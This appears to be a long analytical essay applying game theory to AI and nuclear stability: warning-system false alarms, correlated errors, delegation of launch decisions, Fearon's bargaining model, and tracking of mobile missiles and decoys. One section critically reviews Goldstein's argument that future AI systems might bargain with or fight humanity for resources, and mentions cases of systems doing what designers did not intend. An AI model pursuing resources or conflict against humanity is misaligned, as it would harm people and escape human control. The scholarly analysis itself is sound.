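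Even a tiny difference in how two sides see the same situation can rule out peace. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008), each side receives a private and very accurate estimate of how much peace is worth. The two estimates differ slightly, so neither side knows exactly when the other would attack. A side whose estimate is on the borderline between waiting and attacking has to allow for about an even chance that the other's estimate will lead it to attack. Peace therefore lasts only if waiting is worthwhile at a 50% risk of attack. In the notation used here, *F* must exceed *L* − *M*. If *L* − *M* is 20, peace survives when *F* is 60 but not when *F* is 10. If the two sides saw exactly the same thing, peace would be an equilibrium in both cases.

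This condition remains even as the estimates become more accurate. Better machine analysis on both sides would therefore not be enough, because each side would also have to know that the other saw what it saw. Two rivals that both knew they were using the same model on the same data would come closer to this than two with separate and slightly different systems. Sharing a model could help peace in that respect, although the rivals would also share its errors.

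Chassang and Padro i Miquel also find that more weapons on both sides can make peace easier or harder to sustain. More destructive weapons discourage an attack by making war worse, but they also make it more important to avoid being struck first. *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk* (2010), the published version, reports the same mixed effect and adds that unequal strength can sometimes help peace. The working paper suggests that very destructive weapons usually deter, while moderately powerful ones, such as semi-automatic guns, may be destabilising. This is somewhat reassuring for nuclear rivals, but less so for states that are adding fast conventional drones.

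### What an alarm is worth

A government must estimate *p* before comparing it with the critical risk, and in an emergency the estimate may come from a warning system. How much an alarm should change the estimate depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, which people often overlook.

Suppose that the chance of an attack in a given period is 1 in 10,000. The system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the periods without one. In a million such periods there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. In the remaining 999,900 periods it would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of some 1,099 alarms would be real. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

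P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09.

Thus 91% of the system's alarms are false, even though it is right more than 99% of the time whether or not there is an attack. As in the surprise-attack game, launching during a real attack brings a loss of *M*, launching at a false alarm a loss of *F*, and waiting through a real attack a loss of *L*. With *L* at 100 and *M* at 80, the same system leads to quite different decisions as the prior chance of attack rises.

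| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance after the alarm | Decision if *F* = 10 | Decision if *F* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | Wait | Wait |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | Strike | Wait |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | Strike | Strike |

A false alarm that officers would ignore on an ordinary day could therefore start a war in a crisis, even if the machine was no more likely to raise it. A government might also overestimate the prior chance of an attack. If it believes the chance is 1 in 100 when it is 1 in 10,000, it will conclude after an alarm that an attack is 91% likely when the correct figure is 9%. Machine forecasts of a rival's intentions would affect this prior, so an error in the forecasts would make an error by the warning system more dangerous.

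### The value of an independent check

Suppose an officer then examines each alarm, using evidence the machine does not use, and confirms 95% of the real attacks and only 5% of the false alarms. The table shows what reaches the national leader in a million periods, again with a prior chance of 1 in 10,000.

| What the officer does | False alarms passed on | Real attacks passed on | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real |
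|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every alarm independently | 50 | 94 | 65% |
| Checks half and simply confirms the rest | 525 | 97 | 16% |
| Confirms every alarm | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |

The independent check removes 950 of the 1,000 false alarms. It also stops five real warnings, which is a serious problem if the country's weapons cannot survive a first strike and a much smaller one if they can. An officer who confirms every alarm removes none of the false ones. An officer who checks conscientiously only half the time still lets through more than ten times as many false alarms as one who always checks.

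A human check that adds no information can be more dangerous than no check at all. A leader who knows that nobody has checked the alarm will put the chance of an attack at 9%. If the leader wrongly believes that an officer has checked it independently, the estimate will be 65%, which is enough to justify launching when *F* is 10. Automation bias, which experimenters have measured in other settings, could lead the officer to defer to the machine without any visible change in procedure. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests that trusting a good algorithm slightly too little could be a useful hedge against automation bias in detecting missile attacks.

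The officer also needs evidence separate from the machine's. An officer who studies the same satellite image that the machine misread may make the same mistake, even after thinking hard about it.

### When two systems fail together

The same point applies to a second machine. Two systems that each fail in 1% of cases fail together in 0.01% of cases if they are independent and in 1% if they err on the same inputs, just as a shared fault made the drivers in chicken crash more often. In general, if each fails with probability *e* and their failures correlate at *ρ*, the chance that both fail is

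*e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*).

If *e* is 1%, a correlation of 0.1 makes joint failure about eleven times as likely as it would be with independent systems, and a correlation of 0.5 makes it about fifty times as likely. An engineer who multiplies two small failure rates may therefore greatly underestimate the chance of joint failure, even if both rates are correct.

Suppose the warning system above had a second sensor with the same accuracy. If the two sensors erred independently, alarms from both at once would be real about 99% of the time. If the second sensor always erred when the first did, the figure would remain at 9%. Many sections of a command system can likewise agree that an attack is under way because all of them depend on the same faulty input.

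Whether correlated errors do harm depends on how the two systems' alarms are combined. If both systems must raise an alarm before anyone acts, independent errors make a response to a false alarm less likely. If either can trigger a response, two independent systems with a false-alarm rate of 1% give at least one false alarm in 1.99% of cases, while two identical systems give one in 1%. A designer who worries most about missing an attack may let either system trigger a response and want different sensors, but will have to accept more false alarms.

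Correlated error could also affect rivals who share no equipment. If one event, such as an unusual rocket launch by a third country, caused false alarms on both sides, each might put its forces on alert. Each would then detect real preparations by the other, which would seem to confirm the original alarm. Nobody knows how likely this is, but multiplying the two sides' separate false-alarm rates would underestimate it.

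### A game of delegation

The machines discussed so far only advise. A government may also let them act, usually because they are faster than people. The following game illustrates this choice with invented numbers and is not fitted to any real force.

A and B each decide whether to delegate. A side that delegates alone gains a military advantage worth *g*, and the rival loses the same amount. If both delegate, their advantages cancel out. Each delegating side also causes an accidental war with probability *q*, and this would cost both sides *D*. Each side that delegates therefore adds an expected cost of *qD* to both sides, ignoring the tiny chance of two accidents at once. These are A's payoffs, with losses as negative numbers:

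| | B keeps control | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps control | 0 | −*g* − *qD* |
| A delegates | *g* − *qD* | −2*qD* |

If B keeps control, A gains by delegating when *g* is larger than *qD*. If B delegates, A gets −2*qD* by delegating and −*g* − *qD* by keeping control, so the condition is the same. Delegation is therefore dominant, meaning better whatever the rival does, when *g* is larger than *qD*.

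Suppose *g* is 4 and *D* is 300. If the machine causes an accident 2% of the time, *qD* is 6, so neither side delegates and both score 0. If engineers halve the accident rate to 1%, *qD* falls to 3, both sides delegate, and each scores −6. Neither side gains a military advantage, and the chance of an accidental war rises from zero to about 2% because the machine is now reliable enough for both sides to use.

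The harm is greatest just after delegation becomes attractive. With these numbers, that happens when *q* falls below 1.33%, and each side's expected loss then jumps from 0 to almost 8. Further improvement reduces the loss, to 0.6 at *q* = 0.1%. Horowitz reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. He argues that very slow progress would make accidents less likely because armed forces would see that the systems were not ready, and that fast progress might also make them less likely, by making the systems safe. He sees the greatest risk when there is enough enthusiasm to deploy algorithms that are still unreliable.

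Both sides would gain from a binding promise not to delegate, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But a rival may find it hard to tell whether a person or a program controls a drone, and the drone's owner could switch from one to the other after inspectors had left. Overconfidence makes things worse. If both governments believe that *q* is 1% when it is really 2%, both delegate, and each has an expected loss of 12, not the 6 it predicted.

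### The argument from speed

Many writers expect AI to make war more likely, mainly because machines act so quickly. Horowitz sets out this argument before giving the case against it. Armed forces want to decide and act faster than their opponents. As conventional fighting speeds up, a government may fear losing before it can make a considered decision about its nuclear weapons. It may then plan to launch as soon as it detects an attack, or authorise commanders in advance to launch. Haste also makes people rely more on intuition and deliberate less.

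In the models above, speed would do damage in three ways. If a faster rival can disable more weapons before the other side responds, *L* rises relative to *M* and the critical risk falls. Officers with less time confirm more alarms without checking them. In the delegation game, faster fighting makes the advantage *g* larger, and governments will accept worse machines to get it. If *g* rises from 4 to 7, both sides delegate even with the machine that has a 2% accident rate, and each ends at −12. Baliga and Sjöström point out in *Causes of War* that when a side must respond very quickly to a first strike, there is no time to clear up a misunderstanding.

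### The case that machines reduce the danger

Better sensors lower the risk by producing fewer false alarms. If a machine cut the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% without missing more attacks, there would be 100 false alarms in a million periods instead of 1,000. The rival would also have less to fear from false alarms, so Schelling's cycle of rising sensitivity would start from a lower level. In the example where each side adds half of the other's chance to its own, cutting the starting chance from 1% to 0.1% reduces the final chance from 2% to 0.2%.

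Speed can also help, depending on which task becomes faster. Faster detection could give an officer time to check an alarm properly instead of simply confirming it. People who are tired, angry or badly trained make fatal mistakes, so taking some tasks away from them may prevent some errors.

Secure retaliatory forces do even more. If a country's missiles would survive an attack, it loses little by waiting, so *L* is only slightly above *M*. With *F* at 60, *L* at 100 and *M* raised to 98, the critical risk is about 97%, and a government would wait even after an alarm with a 91% chance of being real. Schelling noted that if both sides were confident that their forces would survive, they would have less need to react quickly to a possible false alarm. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he called for forces that would not have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first warning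 light.

Governments also have good reasons not to delegate the most dangerous decisions. Horowitz argues that leaders dislike limiting their own options, and that armed forces test their systems and want them to work. The United States declared in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. China, France and the United Kingdom have also said they will not bring AI into key nuclear decisions. If leaders mean this, *g* may be too small in the nuclear case for the delegation game to apply.

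These arguments are strong, but better sensors can also lead a government to act on false alarms it would otherwise have ignored. In the earlier example, an alarm had a 9% chance of being real, and a government with *F* at 10 ignored it. With a tenfold lower rate of false alarms, the chance is 50%, and the same government strikes. It previously ignored 1,000 false alarms in a million periods, and now it acts on 100. Schelling warned, for a different reason, that improved warning systems are not always stabilising, since a side may respond by choosing a setting that produces more false alarms. Secure forces avoid the problem, because a government that can safely wait does not have to act even on a persuasive alarm. But they stay secure only while the rival cannot find and destroy them, and better tracking might change that.

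### What each conclusion assumes

The pessimistic conclusion holds only if striking first brings a real advantage, officers stop checking when they are short of time, and rivals value being faster more than they fear an accident. Optimists assume that forces remain secure, that human checks remain independent, and that governments will use the minutes saved by faster detection to think rather than to launch sooner.

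The two sides also disagree, often without saying so, about how likely people are to cause an accident. The delegation game above assumed that forces under human control never cause one. Suppose instead that each government's forces do so with probability *h* when people control them. A government then delegates when *g* exceeds (*q* − *h*)*D*. If *h* is 2% and *q* is 1%, both governments delegate, and each one's expected loss falls from 12 to 6. If *h* is only 0.2%, with the same machine and the same motives, both still delegate, but the loss rises from 1.2 to 6.

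Neither *q* nor *h* is easy to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a machine causes an accident in fewer than 1% of crises, a government would have to put it through about 300 independent crises without an accident. There have been far too few real nuclear crises to test either machines or people this way, and a test on simulated crises would be only as good as the simulation.

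## Models of better analysis of strength, resolve and hidden forces

The two powers in Schelling's model go to war only because each fears the other's weapons. Most wars are also fought over something the rivals could have divided or traded, such as a province. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) asks why they fight over it instead. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division the war would produce. Something must therefore stop reasonable governments from finding such a deal or trusting it. One possible obstacle is ignorance of the rival, which machines might reduce.

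### Settlements that both sides prefer to war

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, B wins it otherwise, and the war costs each side *c* (the costs are set equal for simplicity). War is worth *p* − *c* to A on average, so A prefers any larger share to fighting. B prefers any settlement that leaves A with less than *p* + *c*. If A has a 60% chance of winning and war costs each side 0.1, both prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

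The range disappears if the two sides disagree enough about who would win. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 80%, while B puts it at 50%. A then insists on at least 0.7, B will concede at most 0.6, and no split satisfies both. This happens whenever A's estimate exceeds B's by more than the total cost of war, which is 0.2 here.

Fearon points out that two perfectly rational governments with the same evidence should reach the same estimate. If two governments disagree, they may have different evidence because each keeps military secrets, or at least one of them may be reasoning badly, through wishful thinking or because a modern war is too complicated to work out. Machines could affect both causes by gathering evidence that a government lacks and by analysing the evidence it already has.

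### What better estimates do to the range

The next table assumes that A's true chance of winning is 60% and that war still costs each side 0.1. The estimates are invented.

| Situation | A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides are too optimistic | 80% | 50% | None |
| Both get accurate machines | 61% | 59% | 0.51 to 0.69 |
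| Both hold the same outdated view | 35% | 35% | 0.25 to 0.45 |
| Only A replaces that view with an accurate one | 60% | 35% | None |
| Each has its own model, 12 points off in its own favour | 72% | 48% | None |
| Both use the same flawed model | 80% | 80% | 0.7 to 0.9 |

Accurate machines on both sides restore the range of settlements that both prefer to war. But if only side A has one, that range can disappear, because A now knows that it is stronger than side B believes and will no longer accept the terms B thinks are fair.

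Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan resembles this case. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, and Japan's intelligence service had given him a much clearer picture of the forces in the region. Japan repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar refused to make real concessions, largely because he did not believe the Japanese would dare to fight.

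A sensible government would treat its rival's confidence as evidence that it might have missed something in its own assessment. Designers could build a machine to correct the assessment for this, but the machine would have to judge how much of the rival's confidence was bluff.

In the last row of the table, correlated error keeps the peace at B's expense, whereas in a warning system it can start a war. B accepts between 0.1 and 0.3 of the territory, even though fighting would have been worth 0.3 to it. The settlement may break down if B buys a better model.

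A could show B its machine's analysis to resolve the disagreement, but the analysis might reveal the gap in B's defences that makes A strong, and B would then close it. Japan had the same problem in 1904, because explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. B would also have reason to doubt the analysis, because a weak government has an incentive to forge one that makes it look strong.

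### Reading a rival's resolve

Even if both governments agree about strength, each may not know how much war the other is willing to bear. Suppose both know that A has a 60% chance of winning. A's cost of war is 0.1, while B's is either 0.1, if B is resolute, or 0.3, if B is reluctant. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights. This is a small version of Fearon's game.

Both a reluctant B and a resolute B will accept a demand for 0.7. If A demands 0.9, a reluctant B will accept but a resolute B will fight, and war is worth 0.5 to A. A therefore does better to demand 0.9 if it thinks B is more likely to be reluctant than resolute. The table shows the chance of war when A has a machine that classifies B's resolve.

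| Accuracy of A's machine | 60% chance that B is reluctant | 40% chance that B is reluctant |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | 40% | 0% |
| 55% | 40% | 0% |
| 65% | 14% | 21% |
| 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 90% | 4% | 6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the middle column, A was already gambling, and with a good enough machine it can tell when to stop. In the right-hand column, A was cautious. The machine's judgement leads it to demand more, and that judgement is sometimes wrong. The risk of war jumps from zero to 24% once accuracy passes 60%, and returns to zero only if the machine becomes perfect. A still gains on average from using the machine, so it would not give the machine up because of this risk.

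Overconfidence makes this worse. If A believes that the machine is 90% accurate when it is no better than a coin toss, the chance of war in the right-hand column is 30%. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"?*, fear that leaders will misplace their trust in this way because they may mistake a language model's output for reasoned judgement when it is only statistically likely text. A model that works this way may still be accurate, but its fluency does little to help a leader tell 90% accuracy from 50%.

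The example also assumes that B does nothing to mislead the machine. A reluctant B would like to look resolute, and if it can do so without risk or sacrifice, A learns nothing from it. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected "some blustering" from St Petersburg and largely ignored such warnings. A machine that had read every Russian speech would have had the same difficulty telling resolve from bluster.

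Actions are more informative when a government reluctant to fight would hesitate to take them. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public commitments that would be embarrassing to break. Several of these are convincing partly because they increase the risk of war. Machines might get better evidence from activities that a government does not think to fake, such as fuel deliveries. According to Erskine and Miller, the consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with US special forces have reportedly tested systems that try to anticipate attacks. Once a rival knows which activities such a system monitors, it has a reason to fake those too.

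There may also be a limit to how well anyone can predict a particular war. If A knew exactly which demand would make B fight, it would demand slightly less. The wars that still happen are then those that neither side could rule out with the information it had. *War Is in the Error Term* similarly argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a single outbreak to explaining why a coin came up heads. A machine trained on past wars might learn to identify dangerous disputes but not to predict which of them will end in fighting.

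### Why hidden strength is the harder problem

Both governments could try to avoid this bluffing by reporting their secrets in confidence to an impartial machine mediator, which would then propose a settlement. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, prove results that apply to any such procedure, and to every other pattern of offers and threats, as long as either side can still choose war over the settlement.

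Their proofs use the revelation principle, a theorem that any negotiation, however complicated, has the same outcome as a simpler game in which both sides truthfully report their secrets to a referee. If none of these simpler games is always peaceful, no negotiation can be.

A state can keep secrets about its cost of war or about its strength. Before the Second World War, British officials knew a fair amount about Germany's weapons but not how far Hitler would go. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Egypt and Syria knew that Israel would fight but not how well it would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

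When the costs of war are the only secret, at least one peaceful procedure exists. If both sides know that A would win 60% of the time, a referee can propose 0.6 of the territory for A and 0.4 for B. War would give each side the same share on average, minus its costs, so both accept, however resolute they are. This works only because the settlement ignores resolve. If resolute governments got more, reluctant ones would pretend to be resolute, and only some risk of war could discourage them. Fey and Ramsay prove that a government can gain from being resolute only in negotiations that sometimes end in war. In the example with A's machine, a peaceful procedure would require A to give up trying to profit from B's reluctance, and A has no reason to do so.

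If strength is secret, there may be no procedure that always avoids war. Suppose each government is secretly strong or weak, with equal probability. Two governments of the same kind have even chances against each other, and a strong one beats a weak one 80% of the time. A strong government does not know which kind it faces, so it expects to win 65% of the time. If fighting causes each side losses worth 0.1 of the territory, war is worth 0.55 to a strong government, and a settlement that always avoided war would have to give it at least that much. The settlement would have to give a weak government just as much, because a weak one could claim to be strong, but the two shares would then add up to more than the whole territory.

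In this example, every procedure leaves some risk of war unless the total cost of war is at least 0.3. The cost is only 0.2, so an outside power would have to add 0.1 to the prize to make lasting peace possible. Fey and Ramsay suggest that a superpower or an international organisation might sometimes pay such a subsidy.

Better intelligence could achieve the same thing at less expense. Suppose machines exposed most of what each side was hiding, so that the remaining secrets shifted the odds only from 50% to 60%. A strong government would then expect to win 55% of the time, the threshold would fall to 0.1, and a peaceful procedure would exist, though the proof does not guarantee that the governments would adopt it. AI may also create new secrets about strength, since a satellite can count a rival's drones but cannot show how good their software is.

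### Rapid shifts in power

Two governments that agree on all the facts can still go to war if one of them is about to become much stronger. Suppose governments A and B dispute a territory that yields 1 unit a year, and each year's yield counts for 10% less than the previous year's, so holding all of it forever is worth 10. A has a 30% chance of winning a war this year, but a 70% chance from next year on. A war would cost B 2 units.

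If B waits, A will take nine-tenths of the territory from next year, because B would then rather accept a tenth than fight at such poor odds. Until then, A can offer B at most the whole territory for this year. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.9 to B, while attacking now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2, or 5, so B attacks. A would promise B a bigger share in future, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was strong, which is known as a commitment problem.

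In Fearon's general version, with *δ* as the weight on the next year relative to this one, B attacks when

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift and *c* is B's cost of war. If A's chance rose only to 35%, peace could be worth up to 5.05 to B, just enough to prevent an attack. B does not need to fear that A will attack later. It fears the peace that it will have to accept.

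More accurate forecasts do not help here and can do harm. If B had not noticed that A was about to become stronger, it would have kept the peace. A machine that predicted such a shift would give B a reason to attack, whether or not the prediction was correct.

A can sometimes escape by giving away part of its new strength or limiting its growth. Fearon interprets the old European practice of compensating rivals for territorial gains this way. A state whose advantage came from AI might offer to share the technology or stop improving it. But it would struggle to prove that it had not trained a better model, whereas a province can be handed over in public.

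### Bargaining between people and AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to future AI systems that could replace human labour across much of the economy. He argues that these systems and humanity would be unusually bad at reaching a deal. Each side might misjudge its chances of winning, since AI capabilities are hard to measure and the two sides would analyse information differently. Rapid growth in those capabilities would create the commitment problem just described. They might also fail to limit a war once it began. Human armies can agree to spare each other's cities, but AI systems might have no cities, civilians or territory for humans to spare in return.

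In Fearon's model, the declining side has the motive for a preventive attack, and in a rivalry with AI that side would be humanity. Goldstein's proposed remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, and granting AI systems territory or a role in democratic institutions.

The argument depends on three premises about these systems, one of which is that their goals would conflict with human goals. Goldstein cites a Microsoft chatbot that learned to post racist messages, and a Google DeepMind list of almost 100 cases in which systems did something their designers did not intend. These cases show that training can fail to produce the behaviour designers want, but not that a system would have a lasting goal that a larger share of resources would satisfy, which a bargaining partner needs. To support that claim, he relies on the more general argument that power and resources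 are useful for almost any goal.

The premise that AI systems can reason strategically has more direct support. Goldstein cites a 2024 study in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4 did better than people on most tests of understanding what others believe and want, though such tests are quite different from negotiating over territory.

His remaining premise is that the two sides would have roughly comparable power. Much weaker systems would pose little risk, and he accepts that the model would not apply to vastly stronger ones, which would have no need to bargain. This creates a tension in the argument, because faster growth in AI power worsens the commitment problem but also makes the model stop applying sooner.

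The model also assumes two sides that can each act as a single actor. Goldstein replies that AI systems could organise themselves through online votes, pooled funds and their own police, or could fight a civil war without any government. Perhaps they could, but the model doesn't explain why all the machines would be on one side and all the people on the other, and mixed coalitions seem at least as plausible. The paper's conjecture about what would make such a war more likely is coherent, but its premises are more doubtful than its reasoning.

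### Forces that nobody can find in time

A rival's ignorance about a state's retaliatory nuclear forces can help keep the peace. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is removing this protection. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. States protect these weapons by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, by hiding them on submarines or mobile launchers, and by having many of them. Lieber and Press call hiding a "fail deadly" strategy because, if a rival learns how to find the weapons, an almost invulnerable force can become helpless nearly overnight, and its owner may not realise.

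The time people take to examine satellite images helps protect mobile launchers. If launchers are moving around an area of 250,000 square kilometres, about the size of the United Kingdom, and an analyst needs a minute for each square kilometre, examining one set of images takes about 4,200 hours, or a day's work for some 520 people. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher photographed half an hour ago could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres, if the ground allows. A machine that examined all the images in one minute would reduce the circle to about 1.4 square kilometres.

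This removes only one of the bottlenecks. A long-range missile may take half an hour to arrive, and by then the circle is as large as before, unless the attacker can keep watching the launcher and redirect the missile in flight. The machine also makes mistakes. If it wrongly reports a launcher in 0.1% of the empty squares, it produces about 250 false targets.

During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a policy brief by Lieber and Press, points out that the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process their data much faster. These improvements are good reasons to expect a better result next time, but they do not show how well the United States would find missiles that an opponent is trying to hide.

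The evidence on submarines is more disputed. Lieber and Press note that during parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), a published exchange with them, Snyder and Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for their judgement about American missile submarines. The objection is fair because trailing Soviet submarines decades ago does not show that anyone can find American ones now. But it does not cover other countries' submarines or affect the argument about silos and mobile launchers.

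The sea also limits what analysis can do. Water quickly absorbs light and radar, so submarine hunters mostly listen. A machine might pick out a faint engine in a noisy recording, but it cannot recover a sound that never reached a microphone. On land, the searcher may already have a picture of a mobile launcher that no one has looked at yet. Faster analysis alone therefore probably threatens mobile launchers more than quiet submarines.

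### Destroying every launcher

An attacker that wants to escape retaliation must destroy the whole force. If it destroys each of *n* launchers with probability *s*, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is *s*^*n*.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 50 | Average number of survivors out of 50 | Chance of destroying all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
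| 90% | 0.5% | 5 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 60% | 0.5 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.05 | 82% |

Raising the success rate against each launcher from 90% to 99% turns an attack on 50 launchers that would almost certainly fail into one that will probably succeed. A small error in estimating that rate also makes a large difference. If the attacker believes the rate is 99% when it is really 97%, its chance of destroying all 50 is 22%, not 60%. Even at 99.9%, there is a one in twenty chance that at least one launcher survives. A government would hardly accept that risk to settle an ordinary dispute, but it might if it expected the rival to strike anyway. The better its tracking, the less likely a rival attack has to seem before striking first looks worthwhile.

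A larger force is harder to destroy completely, as the last column shows. Lieber and Press therefore question further arms reductions. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, a cut from 200 launchers to 50 would raise its chance of destroying them all from 13% to 60%. North Korea appears to be adding launchers. According to an article in War on the Rocks, it celebrated the delivery of 250 nuclear-capable launchers in August 2024, when South Korea had already spent almost a decade seeking the ability to hit the North's nuclear weapons first. With the same 99% chance against each launcher, an attacker would have about an 8% chance of destroying all 250. Even if only 50 of them carried nuclear missiles, an attacker that could not identify those 50 would have to hunt all 250.

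Published figures for silos, which are easier targets, show how sensitive these calculations are to small changes in accuracy and reliability estimates. A silo does not move, so the attacker only has to hit it hard enough. Lieber and Press's article estimates that one American submarine-launched warhead had a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and an 80% chance in 2017. Their policy brief of the same year puts the later figure at about 90%. If three warheads were aimed at each silo and succeeded or failed independently, the chance of destroying every one of 200 silos would be about 20% with the article's figure and 82% with the brief's.

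Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose a single fault, such as a software error, causes all the failures by making every strike miss 1% of the time. Each of the 50 launchers still has a 99% chance of being hit, but there is now a 99% chance that all of them are destroyed and a 1% chance that all survive. The average number of survivors is 0.5 either way. An attacker that fears even one retaliatory missile would prefer the shared fault, provided the fault was as rare as the attacker believed.

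The attacker can also choose when to strike. If it can locate each launcher 95% of the time, it can locate all 50 at once only 8% of the time. But if these gaps changed independently every hour, it would be able to locate all 50 about once every 13 hours. In practice, a launcher parked in a tunnel might stay hidden for days. Continuous machine tracking would give the attacker more of these moments to choose from, and the launchers' owner would not know when they occurred.

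### Deceiving the searcher

The owner of the launchers will adapt as the search for them improves. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, describes the missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve in response to each other.

If a defender adds 200 convincing decoys to its 50 launchers, an attacker that cannot tell them apart needs enough weapons for 250 targets. The attacker could save weapons by using a machine to pick out the real launchers, but if the machine mistakes a launcher for a decoy 5% of the time, it has only an 8% chance of finding all 50. The attacker must therefore either buy five times as many weapons or accept that it will probably miss at least one launcher.

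A trick aimed at the machine itself, the kind that Geist and Lohn's "Subversionists" had in mind, could have a larger effect. Suppose the launchers' owner finds a pattern of netting that makes the machine mistake a launcher for a lorry. The same netting would work on every launcher, so the machine's errors would all occur together, and an attack with an estimated 60% chance of complete success might hit almost nothing. The owner has every reason to save its best tricks for a war, so peacetime tests would give little warning of this and the machine's record would look better than its wartime performance.

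The searcher can respond by combining different kinds of sensor. A wooden launcher might fool a camera but not radar or a heat sensor. If a decoy has a 90% chance of fooling each of three sensors, independently, it fools all three only 73% of the time. Better decoys cost more, so the outcome may depend on which side can spend more. Lieber and Press expect rich states to keep their forces secure, at considerable expense, and poorer states with advanced rivals to find this increasingly difficult.

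Deception can protect a force without deterring an attack on it. An attacker that does not realise its machine has been fooled may strike with full confidence and suffer the retaliation it thought it had prevented. The force's owner may also doubt that the netting works and prepare to fire early. Geist and Lohn saw the same danger in tracking systems that merely look capable. A government with good decoys therefore faces something like Japan's difficulty in 1904. It wants its rival to know that an attack would fail, but it cannot prove this without showing the rival how to overcome the deception.

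## Models of threats and promises carried out by machines

Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that giving up the freedom to choose can make a bargainer stronger. This explains why a government might want a machine that it cannot overrule. A rival can hope that a little more pressure will make a leader back down, but once the leader cannot do so, only the rival can prevent a clash.

A human delegate can have the same effect. In an example from Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, player 1 divides $6 by offering player 2 either $1 or $5. If player 2 refuses, both get nothing. Player 2 would take $1 over nothing, so player 1 offers $1. But player 2 could first hire an agent to respond to the offer, under a contract that pays the agent only for refusing $1 or accepting $5. If player 1 has read the contract, it offers $5. *Voluntary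 Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, which also starts from *The Strategy of Conflict*, treats an agent with irreversible instructions as a device that commits a player to a strategy. A machine could be such an agent and would not need to be paid.

### A machine at the wheel

In the game of chicken, suppose A replaces its driver with a machine that always goes straight, and B can see that nobody can stop it. B's best move is then to swerve, and A gets +1. If both sides install such a machine at the same moment, they crash.

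A machine that A installs in secret does not influence B. If B goes straight because it expects A to swerve, they crash, and the machine has only taken away A's chance to avoid it. However, as with the machine that sometimes failed to swerve, B gives way once it thinks the chance of meeting a machine that goes straight is above 1 in 1,000. Because the disaster is so large, a rumour might be enough. But A could spread the rumour without building anything, so B has a reason to ignore it.

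Nuclear strategists imagined a doomsday machine that would automatically answer an attack by destroying both the attacker and its owner. The Soviet Perimeter system came close, although it reportedly left the last step to officers. Such a machine removes the doubt about whether the leader of a ruined country would retaliate. The benefit depends on how serious that doubt was. If a rival would gain 20 from an attack and lose 100 from retaliation, it holds back as long as it thinks retaliation is more than 20% likely. A government that already seems 50% likely to retaliate deters the attack without a machine. Installing one would only add the risk of a malfunction, and at 1% a year the chance of at least one malfunction in 50 years is about 40%.

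### Secret instructions

Armed forces usually keep their machines' instructions secret, which makes the instructions hard to use as commitments. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that secret contracts with delegates do not change the equilibrium outcomes of a game, provided everyone knows that some contract would make the delegate act just as its employer would. In the game of chicken, for example, A might claim that its machine never swerves. B has no reason to believe this, because B knows that A would rather have a machine that swerves if B is going to go straight, and that A can secretly program it to do so.

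Katz also found that contract terms written for other purposes can commit a delegate. A military equivalent might be a drone that continues its attack when it loses radio contact. Its designers may only have wanted it to withstand jamming, but a rival who knows about this behaviour can work out, without seeing the drone's code, that nobody will be able to recall it.

Koçkesen and Ok identified another exception, in games where the players move in turn. Suppose player 1 can see that player 2 has hired an agent but cannot read the contract. Player 1 still does best to offer $5 if it thinks the agent is at least 80% likely to refuse $1. It has some reason to think so, because player 2 would gain little by paying for an agent who accepted $1. This inference is weaker when agents have other uses. A government might automate its air defences because machines react faster than crews, so a rival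 that sees only the hardware cannot conclude that the instructions are tough.

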